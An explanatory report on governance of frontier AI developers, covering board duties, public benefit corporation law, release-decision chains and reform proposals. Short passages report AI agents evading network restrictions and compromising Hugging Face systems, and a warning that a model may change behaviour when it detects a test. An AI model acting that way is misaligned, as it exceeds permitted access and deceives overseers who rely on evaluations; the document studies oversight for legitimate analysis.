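# Board expertise, clear missions and outside oversight at frontier AI developers, and how to test them

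## How frontier AI developers are governed and what reformers propose

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Each has a governance structure, the bodies, rules and reporting lines that determine who may make, review or reverse the company's decisions. Most of this structure comes from ordinary company law, but a few developers have also added trusts, special committees and published safety policies because they believe their own products could cause very severe harm. Critics doubt that these bodies have enough knowledge or power to do their job, and have proposed a range of reforms. There is little direct evidence on whether those reforms would work.

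### What a board does and whom it serves

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves strategy and major commitments, and oversees how management handles risk. Directors do not run the business from day to day. Many hold other jobs, meet a few times a year, and work largely from papers that management has written.

Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those the company or charity serves. Care roughly means informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. Within those limits, courts give directors a lot of discretion. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks at boards deciding whether to adopt AI and finds that the duty to act in the company's best interests hardly constrains them. The directors define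 those interests themselves, and a court that asks only what they believed will find little to fault. The argument concerns companies that use AI, but a developer's board presumably has similar discretion.

Under Delaware company law, which governs many firms with headquarters in California, directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or consciously ignore the warnings such a system produces. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) illustrates this with *Marchand v Barnhill*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream manufacturer. Food safety was the company's most important risk, yet the directors had neither a committee nor a routine for monitoring it. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose central risk is the behaviour of its models. But the standard is low, and a board with a safety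 committee that met and kept minutes would probably satisfy it, even if the members did not understand what they were reading.

Developers differ in whom their directors serve. In an ordinary company, directors serve the company and, through it, the shareholders who elect them. They may spend money on safety if they can defend the spending as good for the business over time. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve a charitable purpose, and the official who can take them to court for neglecting it is usually a state attorney general. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with investors who expect a return, but its directors have to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company's activities affect, and a stated public mission (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). OpenAI's commercial arm and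 Anthropic are both PBCs. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm, while a trust made up of people with no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a majority of its board.

The word "balance" gives directors a lot of discretion. One commentator in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thinks a PBC's board could fire its chief executive while openly expecting a massive loss of shareholder value, and still win in court, if it had weighed shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. This opinion has no legal authority, but if it is right, the PBC form allows directors to put safety first without requiring them to.

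### How a release decision travels

Critics care most about the decision whether to release a new model. Companies differ in the details of how they make this decision, but OpenAI has published enough to follow one from the bottom of the company to the top.

The staff who test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a hardened computer network, know the most about the results. They have seen the raw data and know which tests they ran well. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic's internal report disclosed the gap, but a director would have had to read it closely and know why the techniques mattered to see that the scores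 might be too low.

Even the people who test a model have incomplete knowledge of what it can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold but cannot establish that it has. The final finding is a "holistic judgment" based on automated tests, expert attempts to misuse the model and sometimes outside evaluations. People higher up in the company therefore receive an interpretation of the evidence and have to decide how far to trust those who made it.

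The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the model next. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Its members learn about the model from the two reports and from whatever else they think to ask about.

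Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's advice. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person has the group's recommendation but also knows about launch dates, rivals' plans and investors' expectations, which affect the decision but do not appear in a safety report.

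The board becomes involved after that. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. The written policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, goes further and gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Neither arrangement is typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' published policies, found that only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee, and that chief executives had substantial discretion in most decisions to go ahead or stop. Directors see the case as a summary of a summary, usually from people who have already made up their minds.

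Developers may not consult outsiders at all. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek the views of external experts. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers. An outside assessor (a person or organisation the developer does not employ) must rely on what the developer shows them and what they can work out in the time allowed.

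In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was redrafting the framework that sets out this path. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage of a model's life, from research in sealed-off test environments, through use by the company's own employees, to public release. That seems a real improvement in design, because a committee that reviews only the final release decision misses most of its chances to affect the outcome. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that hundreds of decisions may come before a release, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and that by the end these can make the release close to inevitable.

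### The complaint, and what it would take to answer it

The critics' main complaint is that overseers understand the systems less well than the people they oversee, get their information from those same people, and often have to decide quickly.

An episode at OpenAI in 2026 shows how serious the information problem can be. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during internal training and testing, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Since specialists with full access needed about two months, a board committee relying on them could hardly have known sooner.

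Reformers sometimes ask for oversight that "matches the sophistication" of the systems. This makes more sense as a demand about particular decisions, since overseers can't match the sophistication of frontier models that nobody, including their builders, fully understands. Applied to decisions, the demand has five requirements. Rosenbacke and colleagues name four of them: information, authority, independence and time. The fifth is expertise, which is separate from information because a director can have the right report and not understand it.

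- Expertise is the ability to look at a safety report and notice what is missing from it. A director does not need to be able to train a model, any more than a hospital's directors need to operate.
- Information means a route to the facts that does not run entirely through the managers whose decision is under review.
- Speed means finishing the review while the decision can still change. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.
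- Authority is a decision right, the formal power to take, block or reverse a given decision. Being able to advise against a release falls short of it.
- Independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer.

A structure can have four of these features and still fail because it lacks the fifth. The features also conflict with one another. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the developers, used to work for them, or hold shares in them, so a board that recruits for expertise may lose independence, while a board of distinguished outsiders may lack expertise. A careful check may also take longer than the launch schedule allows.

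### Three families of proposal

Some proposals aim to make the board more capable by appointing directors who understand AI and risk management, setting up a risk committee, and giving the board its own source of information. The usual suggestion for that source is internal audit, a unit inside the company but independent of management that checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a unit would give directors a more accurate picture of current risk and give whistleblowers a point of contact. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want to separate the person who manages a given risk, the board-level body that oversees management's decisions about it, and the auditors who can challenge both. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows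 work down, can be captured by senior management, and helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. All these proposals assume that better-informed directors will oversee management more actively.

A second approach is to clarify the company's mission. Directors who have to balance profit, public benefit and the interests of everyone affected can defend almost any choice as a balance. Reformers would have the company's founding documents state which aim comes first when they conflict, and perhaps what must happen then. Directors could cite that text to block a lucrative release, and would have to explain themselves if they let it through. But directors would still need a way to learn what is happening in the laboratory, and a clear mission may not change what they want. Many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of its commercial company, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita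 professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Proposals for outside oversight, by contrast, assume that insiders, however expert and well-meaning, will not reliably say no to their own company. The mildest versions have outside assessors test a model before release. Stronger ones use embedded assessors, who work inside the developer for a period with access to internal material. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed their companies to using embedded assessors. Anthropic cited bank supervision as its model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate through known steps from a question to an order, with the power to act if necessary.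 An assessor with only a desk at the company and a right to publish has none of these safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that even a supervisor with real power would depend on the developer for access and expertise, and that the public would struggle to judge whether the supervisor was any good.

The families of proposals are compatible, and most reformers want some mixture, but it is less clear how the parts should fit together. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves the division of labour among internal audit, outside evaluations, safety teams and the board to further research.

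### What it means to test a proposal

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggest identifying the assumptions behind any AI governance proposal and asking, among other things, whether its mechanisms would achieve its aims. They applied this approach to five prominent American proposals and found that most relied on skilled people and good processes, but that the proposals differed on which techniques best reduce harm.

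For a governance structure, that question has three parts, each depending on the one before. First, does the structure exist on paper, meaning that a text binding the company gives an identifiable body the right to make certain decisions? Second, does it change decisions, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard? Third, do the changed decisions reduce harm? A yes to one question is only weak evidence of a yes to the next.

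Institutions adopt respectable procedures and carry on as before often enough that organisational theorists have a name for it, decoupling. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop a release "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Using a power does not guarantee that the decision will last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

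Counting interventions is also not enough, because frequent stops could reflect an alert overseer or sloppy work lower in the organization. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, which is a better measure but one that outsiders can rarely see. In 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Such a delay might come from the board's committee, the advisory group or the chief executive, and only the internal record could show which of them caused it.

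The effect of governance on harm is even harder to measure. These structures are meant to prevent catastrophes that are rare by definition. OpenAI's severe risks, for example, include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A badly governed developer could go years without such an incident, and there are too few developers to compare the well governed with the rest. Evidence about harm therefore has to come mostly from other industries, and that evidence has its own problems. For instance, Schuett cites research associating internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that invest in auditors may already be better run.

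Each kind of evidence about frontier developers reaches a different distance along the chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and institutional theory | Where structures tend to fail, and why | No link directly, though it suggests where to look |
| Charters, statutes, legal agreements and company policies | Who holds which decision right | Paper |
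| Scorecards of published policies | How complete and specific the texts are | Paper |
| Expert surveys | What informed people expect to help | No link directly, only opinion about each |
| Case histories | Whether anyone used a power under pressure, and what followed | Decisions, one case at a time |
| Studies of other industries | Whether firms with a given structure had fewer failures | Harm, but outside AI and often only as a correlation |
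| Field trials | What happens when researchers change one feature of oversight and hold the rest steady | Decisions, and harm where it is common enough to measure |
| Drills | Whether a warning reaches the right person in time and the stop works | Decisions, under rehearsed conditions |

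## Why overseers can fail, according to legal and institutional theory

Economists and lawyers who study oversight usually begin with the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different goals. A company's board is the principal and its chief executive is the agent. Inside an AI developer, the chief executive is in turn the principal of the teams that train and test models. Such delegation is common and often works. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes its success to the principal's ability to monitor the agent, judge the results and take the task back. All three depend on information, most of which the agent holds.

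The problem gets worse when the agent also controls the people who could correct its account. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found this arrangement at OpenAI. Under the company's rules in 2024, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. If the testing team reported a danger, the group could disagree and recommend doing nothing. The board could veto management's decision, but it depended on groups the chief executive controlled to learn when a veto might be needed.

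Oversight can fail even when nobody lies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who shares information with directors partly to get their advice. If an AI system can give that advice instead, the chief executive shares less. In the model, companies respond by choosing less independent boards, because a chief executive will talk to them more freely, and the chief executive becomes harder to remove. Giving the board its own AI tools only partly solves the problem. The model is mathematical and uses no data from real boards, but it gives a reason to worry that making a board more independent could leave it less informed.

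*AI and Corporate Governance*, from the business school INSEAD, is much more hopeful about the same technology, arguing that AI could narrow the gap between what managers and directors know and keep directors' attention on the company between meetings. That seems plausible for a director facing 400 pages of board papers, but AI helps less if the papers leave out the important test result. At a frontier developer, directors might well be using the company's own model.

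The assumption that the agent and the overseer want different things is also questionable. It fits a chief executive trying to meet a launch date better than it fits safety staff, who may care more about the risks than the directors do. If they do, the weak point is the management between the staff and the directors, and the remedy is to make sure the staff's findings reach the directors.

### Can an unusual company resist the profit motive?

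Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that better design would be enough. He made his argument in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. It builds on "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way public companies shed their social commitments over time.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how the threat of a takeover can lead directors to put profit first. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by making it dirty. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each holds too few shares to decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and they sell. Directors who see this coming adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. Many directors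 also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

OpenAI and Anthropic took away much of the shareholders' power to do this, but Tallarita argues that the profit motive can still influence companies in other ways. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors write about one another's work, highlights two. A rival can hire the staff, as Microsoft was ready to do with Altman, and so get most of what makes the company valuable without buying any shares. And a company whose rules actually prohibited pursuing profit would raise less money than competitors with vague rules, so the companies with the strictest designs would tend to be the weakest.

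*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the designers restrained the wrong people. The main concern is "superstakeholders", meaning employees with shares and the large technology companies that supply money and computing power. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 illustrates this concern. Its employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). All seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the directors. Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". The blogger thezvi read the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

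Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see the power to override a company's mission guardians as a strength. They agree that guardians may do too little, but think that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream for sale in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell it there. Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's 2023 crisis in a similar way, and approve of Anthropic's "kill switch". When they wrote, a large enough majority of stockholders could use it without the founders' unanimous consent.

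The disagreement is about whether overseers are more likely to intervene recklessly or to fail to intervene when necessary, and two companies provide too little evidence to settle it. An overseer whom investors can remove will probably avoid reckless interventions, but may also avoid necessary ones.

A different objection is that Tallarita treats the unusual forms as more alike than they are. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* distinguishes companies that exist mainly to pursue a social mission from companies that mainly earn income for a charitable parent to spend. It places Anthropic in the first group and today's OpenAI in the second. The distinction matters because a guardian that is a foundation funding good works from the company's profits has its own reason to protect those profits.

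Tallarita leaves some room for company governance. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him conceding that a "waterproof" design may be possible, though "no corporate planner has come up with one". There had been only a handful of attempts by then, so this is weak evidence that nobody can. He thinks the best hope is to make safety profitable. The Korea Times' opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) develops a version of this idea in which public investors demand audited safety controls, much as American securities law already makes companies account for their financial controls. Investors would have good reason to demand protection against accidents that sink the share price, but much less reason to pay for preventing harm that falls mostly on other people, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company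 is worth.

He also sees a risk in filling boards with AI experts. He argues that directors need "cognitive distance", a view of the risks that differs from the developers' own, and suspects that the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because so many members came from the field. He doesn't think independence from investors and executives is enough either, since a director with no stake in the profits may have no particular reason to work hard for the public. Gatti argues more generally that courts can leave ordinary directors alone because pay, takeovers and the market for capital all push them towards the investors' interests, but that no comparable pressures push directors towards public safety.

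### Protecting the people who raise the alarm

Caputo accepts much of Tallarita's scepticism about boards and looks below board level within the company. His model is the independent agency, a part of government that the president can't fully direct. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities. A president who wants lower interest rates before an election therefore has few ways to punish a governor who refuses.

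He would give OpenAI's testing team and Safety Advisory Group three similar protections. The board would ratify appointments, whereas in 2024 it was only consulted. Members would be protected against removal. The company would set aside money for their work that did not depend on its continued growth, so that someone who stood up to the chief executive would not risk their livelihood. The protected teams would report directly to the board, which overlaps with proposals for internal audit.

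Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow the company down, because they could put obstacles in front of decision-makers and because money and time spent on safety can't go toward delivering AI's benefits. He also concedes that American law has been turning against independent agencies for roughly these reasons, at least since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v CFPB*. He replies that the case for insulation is stronger inside the company, because a president at least serves the public, whereas a developer's commercial side has aims that differ from the public's. Even with insulated teams, he thinks outside regulation would be necessary.

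The proposal fits the problem he found at OpenAI quite closely, but the comparison with the Federal Reserve is weaker on accountability. Rost notes that legislators, helped by staff economists, can see whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, but a safety team has no equivalent measure. If nothing terrible happens, the team may have done excellent work or none at all. Protection from removal would keep timid or incompetent members in place as well as brave ones. Separate funding would also do little about company shares that staff already own.

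### A second board, required by law

Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, considers all voluntary arrangements too weak to withstand the commercial pressure on developers. Carter proposes that Delaware create a new legal class of company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with obligations set by statute. The model is the German two-board company, in which a management board runs the business, a separate supervisory board appoints and dismisses the managers, and nobody may sit on both. An American company has a single board, and the chief executive is often a member.

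Carter's version would have a management board and a technical oversight board, each with defined authority. Development would also have to pass mandatory checkpoints, so some decisions would be made long before release, when it is easier to say no. Because the duties would be set by statute, founders and shareholders could not vote to remove them, as they might vote to dissolve a trust.

A developer that disliked the new class could, however, move out of Delaware unless other states or Congress followed, because a company can choose where it incorporates and that state's law governs its internal affairs. A second, technical board would not solve the information problem either unless it had its own staff and access to the models. Without them, it would rely heavily on management's reports, as German supervisory boards do. Large German companies also give employees seats on the supervisory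 board. If Delaware copied this, the equity-holding staff whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises concerns about would help run the body meant as a counterweight.

### When nobody can evaluate the system

Every design so far assumes that someone can tell whether a model is dangerous. Rost calls the general form of this assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost argues that theories of governance have relied on this assumption without stating it.

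When overseers can assess an institution's performance, a weakness in one check leaves the others in place. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its leaders, and politicians can eventually appoint different ones. These three checks seem independent, but they all depend on the overseers' ability to assess performance, so they would fail together if a system were too capable for overseers to assess at all. The overseers couldn't follow its published reasoning, tell a good answer from a bad one when they questioned it, or know when to impose a penalty.

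Rost extends the argument to legitimacy (whether people can assess the reasons for decisions that bind them) and to people's ability to contest those decisions. In his account, the power to correct or shut down a system, limits on its mandate, and resilience under stress have problems for other reasons, and he thinks better design could help with the last two.

Rost's argument is partly circular. He calls the gap in ability "radical" once it degrades the mechanisms that used to work, so a radical gap degrades them by definition. Whether any real overseer has reached that point remains an open question. His example is an imagined superintelligence with a constitutional role in government, whereas a developer's board oversees human managers whom it can question and replace.

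That difference is narrowing. The Korea Times article reports that Claude now writes more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code and carries out some safety audits. According to the same article, Anthropic's prospectus warns that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects a test, and may act in ways that human reviewers struggle to assess in time. Managers who can't evaluate the work can't give the board a reliable account of it, even if they are honest.

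Even so, checking work is often easier than doing it. Rost acknowledges research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models. He also assumes a single superintelligent system, but several systems with different objectives might check one another. Under a rule that forbids release until the developer has demonstrated safety, directors could refuse even if they didn't fully understand the demonstration. They would sometimes block a safe model, and the rule would soon come under commercial pressure, but a board's lack of understanding would no longer lead automatically to approval.

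Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for signs of the pattern in six existing arrangements, from software that scores criminal defendants to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and rates each on six dimensions, from strong to failing. Legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions look strained more consistently than the power to correct systems. But he made all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may also be badly designed. Two of his cases suggest that design matters a lot. He rates accountability as strained for sentencing software, which predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers, but as strong for US regulation of AI medical devices, where the gap in ability is larger.

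### A warning on its way to the board

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. An engineer finds a hazard, and the warning has to pass through four people to reach the board. Each forwards it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, so the warning is more likely to be lost than delivered even though each person is fairly conscientious.

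The company then adds a second route, perhaps a direct line from the safety team to a board committee, which works half the time and fails independently of the first. The board now misses the warning only if both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30 percent, so the warning arrives about 70 percent of the time.

But the engineer knew about the hazard because an evaluation caught it. Suppose both routes depend on that evaluation, and it misses the hazard 40 percent of the time. The board then hears about the hazard only if the evaluation catches it and at least one route works, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.70, or 42 percent. With the first route alone, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.41, or about 25 percent. The second route still helps a good deal, but the two together barely exceed the 41 percent that the first route alone gave when the evaluation was certain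 to have caught the hazard.

| Change to the two-route arrangement | Chance that the board hears |
|---|---|
| None: both routes share one evaluation | 42% |
| Each of the four people forwards with probability 0.95 | 54% |
| A third independent route, also working half the time | 51% |
| Any number of further routes | Never above 60% |
| Each route has its own independent evaluation, equally fallible | 47% |
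| Three routes, each with its own evaluation | 63% |

Caputo's protections would mainly raise the 0.8s, by making people less afraid to pass on bad news. A second board of the kind Carter proposes could add another route. Neither change can get past the 60 percent ceiling while everyone relies on the same test. Rost's argument applies to this limit. Separate evaluations can exceed the ceiling, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two teams using the same method on the same model may well miss the same problem.

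The calculation also leaves out what directors do with a warning, which is Tallarita's main concern, and it leaves out false alarms. If people forward nearly everything, the serious warnings will be hard to find among the trivial ones.

Theory can help locate the weak points in a design, such as a long chain or a shared test, and suggest which repairs would be wasted, but it can't supply the probabilities. If each of the four people forwarded serious warnings 99 percent of the time, the original single route would deliver 96 percent of them instead of 41 percent, with no change to the organisation chart.

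## What a stated mission legally requires of a company

When a warning reaches the board, directors have to weigh it against the money the model would earn and the good it might do, and the company's stated mission should guide them. Reformers who want clearer missions argue that the present wording lets directors justify almost any decision. They are largely right, but the law matters as much as the wording, because the same mission statement binds a charity more tightly than a company with shareholders.

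### The wording and how it has changed

OpenAI has written its purpose into several documents that differ in legal force. The most binding is the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which creates the organisation and limits what it may do. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, reports that the certificate commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" and rules out working for anyone's private gain. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI.

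The nonprofit must also describe its mission on its yearly tax return, and that description has changed the most. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax return | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aimed to develop digital intelligence for the good of "humanity as a whole", free of any need to earn money for investors, and to share its plans openly |
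| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Made it the mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and to deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity" |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax return, and he connects the change to OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profit. The change probably has less legal effect than it appears to. A tax return can't amend a certificate of incorporation, and the 2024 statement repeats the core of the purpose in the certificate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce that purpose,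 also still read safety into it. In September 2025 they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission mandated safe deployment, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

Anthropic's purpose has changed less. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 certificate committed it to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, keeps the later wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and reported its warning that the company might not achieve that purpose.

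Both purposes leave room for opposite decisions. A director of OpenAI could vote to slow down, since the certificate doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI. Greg Brockman, its president, once said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Another director could vote to speed up, citing the Charter's claim that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. OpenAI's tax returns from 2021 to 2023 also gave building AGI as its mission.

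In Anthropic's mission, "responsible" doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, and "long-term" can justify either waiting to avoid a permanent harm or moving fast to gain influence over what comes later. "Development and maintenance" also implies that the company keeps building. A director who thought humanity would be better off if Anthropic stopped would find it harder to argue for stopping than a director at OpenAI, which can fulfil its mission by helping others achieve it.

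### How a Delaware board balances

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their boards must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose. Delaware's statute doesn't set weights or an order of priority for these three. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the PBC form as ensuring that the company's mission and commercial success "advance together", which leaves out the cases where they don't.

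Suppose the directors delay a model, the company loses $1 billion, and a shareholder sues. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a director has met the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The judge would check whether the directors had read the safety reports and whether any of them had a personal conflict. Owning the company's shares doesn't create such a conflict by itself. The judge wouldn't decide whether the directors had struck the best balance, and the same lenient test would apply if they had released the model to avoid the loss.

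Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Directors do not owe the public a duty to balance these interests well, so someone harmed by a model would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

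The 2 percent and $2 million thresholds are far apart for companies this large. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, held 26 percent of OpenAI's commercial company, a stake worth about $130 billion. That put the whole company at about $500 billion and a 2 percent holding at about $10 billion. Estimates of Anthropic's value before its listing ran as high as $2 trillion, which would put 2 percent at $40 billion. Now that its shares trade publicly, a holding of $2 million is enough, or about a millionth of the company at that value. An advocacy group could plausibly raise that much, although it would still face the lenient standard in court.

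In a second letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless". The signatories, who include Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on PBCs, knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced this obligation since Delaware introduced PBCs more than a decade earlier. The lack of cases could partly reflect good behaviour, or that many PBCs are small and privately held. But the shareholders with the right to sue also tend to gain when directors favour profit, which gives them less reason to do so.

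Control over appointments doesn't solve this because, as the same letter explains, a director chosen by a nonprofit parent has the same duty to balance as one chosen by investors. The parent could dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would owe the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. OpenAI's previous commercial company avoided the problem because it was a limited liability company, a type of company that can set its own duties by contract. Its operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The campaigners wanted the new company's certificate to do the same.

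### What an attorney general can enforce

A charity's directors serve only its purpose, and they answer for it to a state attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there, and neither official needs to own shares to hold directors to account.

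OpenAI's restructuring shows that this power can change a decision. In December 2024 the company proposed that its commercial arm run the business while the nonprofit funded work in fields such as health and education. The Delaware department reports that OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in taking credit, but the plan did change while the officials were reviewing it. OpenAI wanted them to agree not to object, which gave them leverage they won't have over an ordinary product launch. Their authority also covers the nonprofit's directors and reaches the commercial company mainly through them.

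The attorneys general used their leverage to restore part of the old ranking of mission above profit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the commercial company's certificate must require its directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same limit applies to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

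Under the memorandum, the commercial company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can terminate the agreement alone.

The priority clause covers less than the old operating agreement did. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* points out that directors still balance the mission against shareholders' interests on matters the clause doesn't cover. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the clause but regretted that it didn't explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. The clause's effect depends heavily on who decides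 whether something is a safety issue or ordinary business. The date of a training run or the share of computing power for safety research could be classified as either, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it distinguished the two.

Directors might also consider money as a means to the mission. The clause prevents a director from favouring a release because shareholders would profit. It is less clear whether the clause also rules out arguing that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay at the frontier, and must stay there to benefit humanity. The Charter supports that argument, and a sincere director might well believe it.

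### Musk v. OpenAI

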